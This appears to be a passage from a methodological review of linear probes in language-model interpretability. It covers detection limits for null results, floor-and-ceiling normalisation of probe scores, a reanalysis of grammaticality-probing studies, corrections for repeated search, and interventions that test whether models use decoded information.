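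If the real target gives a null result in the same pipeline, the researcher can report that a signal explaining 5% or more of the target's variance along one of the 96 high-variance directions is unlikely. The researcher can't report "no linear signal", because the result provides almost no evidence about the other 4,000 directions. The planted test also shows whether more labels would help. With 20,000 training texts, a low-variance signal with a population R² of 0.20 would give a held-out R² of 0.10.

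Planting a signal along a random direction would make the pipeline look more sensitive than it is, because the 96 high-variance directions in this example account for about 70% of the variance of a typical random projection. The researcher should plant signals in high-variance and low-variance directions separately.

### How studies have used detection limits

Truong (2026) used a planted signal to check a null result in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Truong tested whether 15 measurements of a small transformer could identify training checkpoints that would respond alike to a temporary change in training. The measurements appeared to improve the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of control runs did at least as well. The test detected a planted linear signal only when it was substantially larger than the corresponding signal in the real measurements.

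Truong concludes that the null result is unlikely to be due to an insensitive test. This conclusion holds for signals as large as the planted one, but the test could have missed a real signal of the size measured.

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) measured sensitivity on simulated data, using the same linear probe and detection rule as its main analysis. With 10,000 examples, the upper bound on the chance of detection reached 80% at an information gain of 0.0030 nats with 8 features and 0.0049 nats with 22. The largest gain in the main linear-probe comparison was 0.0021 nats, below both values, so the study never concludes that an effect is exactly zero.

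Controlling for other variables can also reduce sensitivity. Braun tested a method for detecting whether a model had seen benchmark questions in training. With a poorly chosen control variable, power fell from 0.825 to 0.450, while the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. Checking only for false alarms would have missed the problem. Braun recommends reporting every null result with a detection floor, the smallest effect the method can reliably detect.

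### Reading a weak score against a floor and a ceiling

Even an accurate estimate of a weak signal can be hard to interpret. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the R² that the best predictor could reach from a chosen set of simple inputs, such as word counts. The ceiling is the R² that the best predictor could reach from everything the model received. The normalised score is

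(probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose two probes each have an R² of 0.10. If the first has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 0.12, it recovers 83% of the available range. If the second has a floor of 0.09 and a ceiling of 0.90, it recovers about 1%. The first score is low because the input contains little information about the target, not because the model has discarded it.

Garg tested this on small transformers that estimated an average effect from several simulated studies. A probe predicted the studies' total precision, which depends on a hidden quantity the model had to infer. When the test data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the normalised score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The new data contained less information about the target, but the transformer still represented about the same share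 of that information.

Garg also applied the method to published probes of language models. For Othello, a predictor given who had placed each disc, but not which discs had since flipped, reached an accuracy of 0.80. The linear probe for black, white and empty reached 0.74, while the probe for mine, yours and empty recovered 92% of the range above its own floor. For probes of users' age, gender, education and social status, a classifier using only the text of the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes had little room to score higher.

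A score below the floor doesn't prove that the activations add nothing to the simple inputs. The model may have discarded some of the simple information and added something new. Garg's alternative is to give a probe both the activations and the simple inputs, then measure how far its score rises above the floor.

Normalising doesn't correct a failed estimator. If the running example had a floor of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.25, its population R² of 0.20 would give a normalised score of 75%. On the same activations, a tuned probe would score 25% with 20,000 examples and −20% with 1,000. Researchers usually have to estimate the floor and ceiling with fitted models, so those estimates can be wrong too. Garg notes that underestimating either one inflates the normalised score, so missing signal when estimating the floor could produce a false positive for the probe.

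### A published set of null results

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) is a good case for applying these checks. Li and Kim asked whether 25 language models separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They trained probes on example sentences from linguistics publications and tested them on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence breaks a grammatical rule.

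A probe succeeded on a dataset if its average accuracy over 100 runs was significantly higher, by at least 5 percentage points, than that of probes with shuffled labels. Success rates ranged from 13.4% of datasets for Pythia-14m to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. That leaves 58 null results for the smallest model and 4 for the largest.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, had studied the same property two months earlier. Their training data were ordinary sentences and copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled.

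| | Li and Kim | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 25, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters | 6, with 1 to 9 billion parameters |
| Probe | Mean difference, no penalty to tune | Logistic regression with a tuned penalty |
| Training sentences | 1,600 | Up to 80,000 |
| d | 128 to 5,120 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Layer | Last | Best on validation data |
| Main score | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC and accuracy on pairs |

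Li and Kim don't list d, so the values in the table come from the models' public configurations. These values make it unlikely that a shortage of data relative to dimensions explains the pattern. Pythia-14m has 128 dimensions, or 12.5 training sentences per dimension, while Qwen3-14B has 5,120 dimensions and only 0.3 sentences per dimension. If the directions had equal variances and the classes were one standard deviation apart, the mean difference would reach an accuracy of about 67% in Pythia-14m and 55% in Qwen3-14B, compared with a best possible accuracy of 69% in both. A data shortage should therefore hurt the larger model more, but the larger model succeeded far more often.

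Other estimator failures are still possible for Pythia-14m. The mean difference ignores correlated noise, and in other experiments it has scored far below tuned probes on the same activations. The last layer may also be a poor choice, since Wang and colleagues generally found the best results in middle layers. They didn't test Pythia-14m, so their results can't explain its 58 null results.

The fixed threshold could hide a signal too. Suppose a probe scores every grammatical sentence 3 and every ungrammatical one 2. With the threshold at 0, it calls them all grammatical and has an accuracy of 50%, although it ranks every pair correctly. Li and Kim also measured how often the probe ranked pairs correctly. In small models, it did so much less often than a comparison of the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. That suggests the threshold isn't the only problem in small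 models.

The 5-point rule also excludes some weak signals. If the scores are Gaussian, a probe can have an AUROC of nearly 0.57 and still fail the rule, even with the best threshold.

Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B appear in both studies. Wang and colleagues grouped BLiMP into 12 categories, and their probes had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.94 on every category in these models. So if Li and Kim's probe fails on one of these models, that doesn't show that the model lacks a linear signal for the whole category. But a category can include several datasets, and the model could still lack a signal for one of them. The studies also differ in their training data, layers, probes and scores, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

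Li and Kim acknowledge that a mean-difference probe may miss some distinctions that exist. Reporting AUROC for each dataset would test whether the threshold explains the null results, without any new training. Fitting tuned probes at every layer would test whether the choice of estimator or layer explains them. For any results that remained null, planting signals would show how weak a signal the probes could detect.

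Training and testing on the same dataset would show whether the original probe failed because its direction didn't transfer. Li and Kim did this for 40 datasets. However, they describe sampling individual sentences at random, so about 80% of test sentences would have a near-identical partner with the opposite label in the training set. As with the city statements, that could lower the scores. Putting both sentences of a pair in the same split would avoid this.

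### False positives from repeated search

Trying more layers, penalties and estimators raises the chance of finding a real signal, but also of finding a false one. If a researcher tests 32 layers with a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

Aamir and Bin Adil's search over attention heads shows how high the best score can be by chance. They tested 336 heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the best had an AUROC of 0.742. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the search, the best head reached at least 0.742 in about 5% of shuffles. No head in that model passed the corrected test. Comparing the best real score with the best score from each shuffle accounts for the whole search, even if the heads are correlated.

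Dividing the false-alarm rate by 32 raises the required score from 1.64 to 2.95 standard deviations above chance, so the test needs about 2.3 times as many examples to reach 80% power. A researcher can instead use one part of the data to choose the layer, penalty and estimator, then run a single test on the rest.

Even a result that survives this correction may not reflect anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained linear probes for sentiment on the language model BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from probes on the random copies. Random networks still pass on information about the words in a sentence, which is often enough to predict its sentiment. The test also has limited power, so this result doesn't show that training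 added nothing.

### Decodable but unused

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* compared unpenalised and ridge probes for birth year in Llama-2-7B. It tested each probe's direction by replacing the component of one person's activation along that direction with the component from another person's. If the model uses the direction, its predicted birth decade should move towards the second person's.

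| Direction | Variance along it | Squared error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | – | 13.7 |
| Unpenalised probe | 0.02 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe, alpha = 10,000 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the swaps themselves | 8.3 | 6.4 |

Swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect. Someone who tried only that probe might have concluded that the model doesn't use birth-year information at that layer, so a poor estimator can also cause a false negative in an intervention. The ridge probe also predicted new examples better, with a squared error of 0.28 compared with 0.38 for the unpenalised probe.

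Accurate predictions on held-out data show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised probe's held-out error was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet intervening along the unpenalised probe's directions barely changed the output.

The ridge results have limits. *Pretty Linear Liars* chose the penalty by its effect on interventions, not by prediction error, and it tested only one large language model. The theory covers regression probes but not logistic ones.

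Aamir and Bin Adil also tested whether the models use the directions their probes found, by removing those directions from the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the probe's AUROC was 0.778, this lowered the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers for wrong ones by 4.8 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the AUROC was a weaker but statistically significant 0.632, the rate fell by 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from a 5.9-point fall to a 2.1-point rise. They interpret the second result as no effect, but the interval includes the 4.8-point fall seen in the 7B model.
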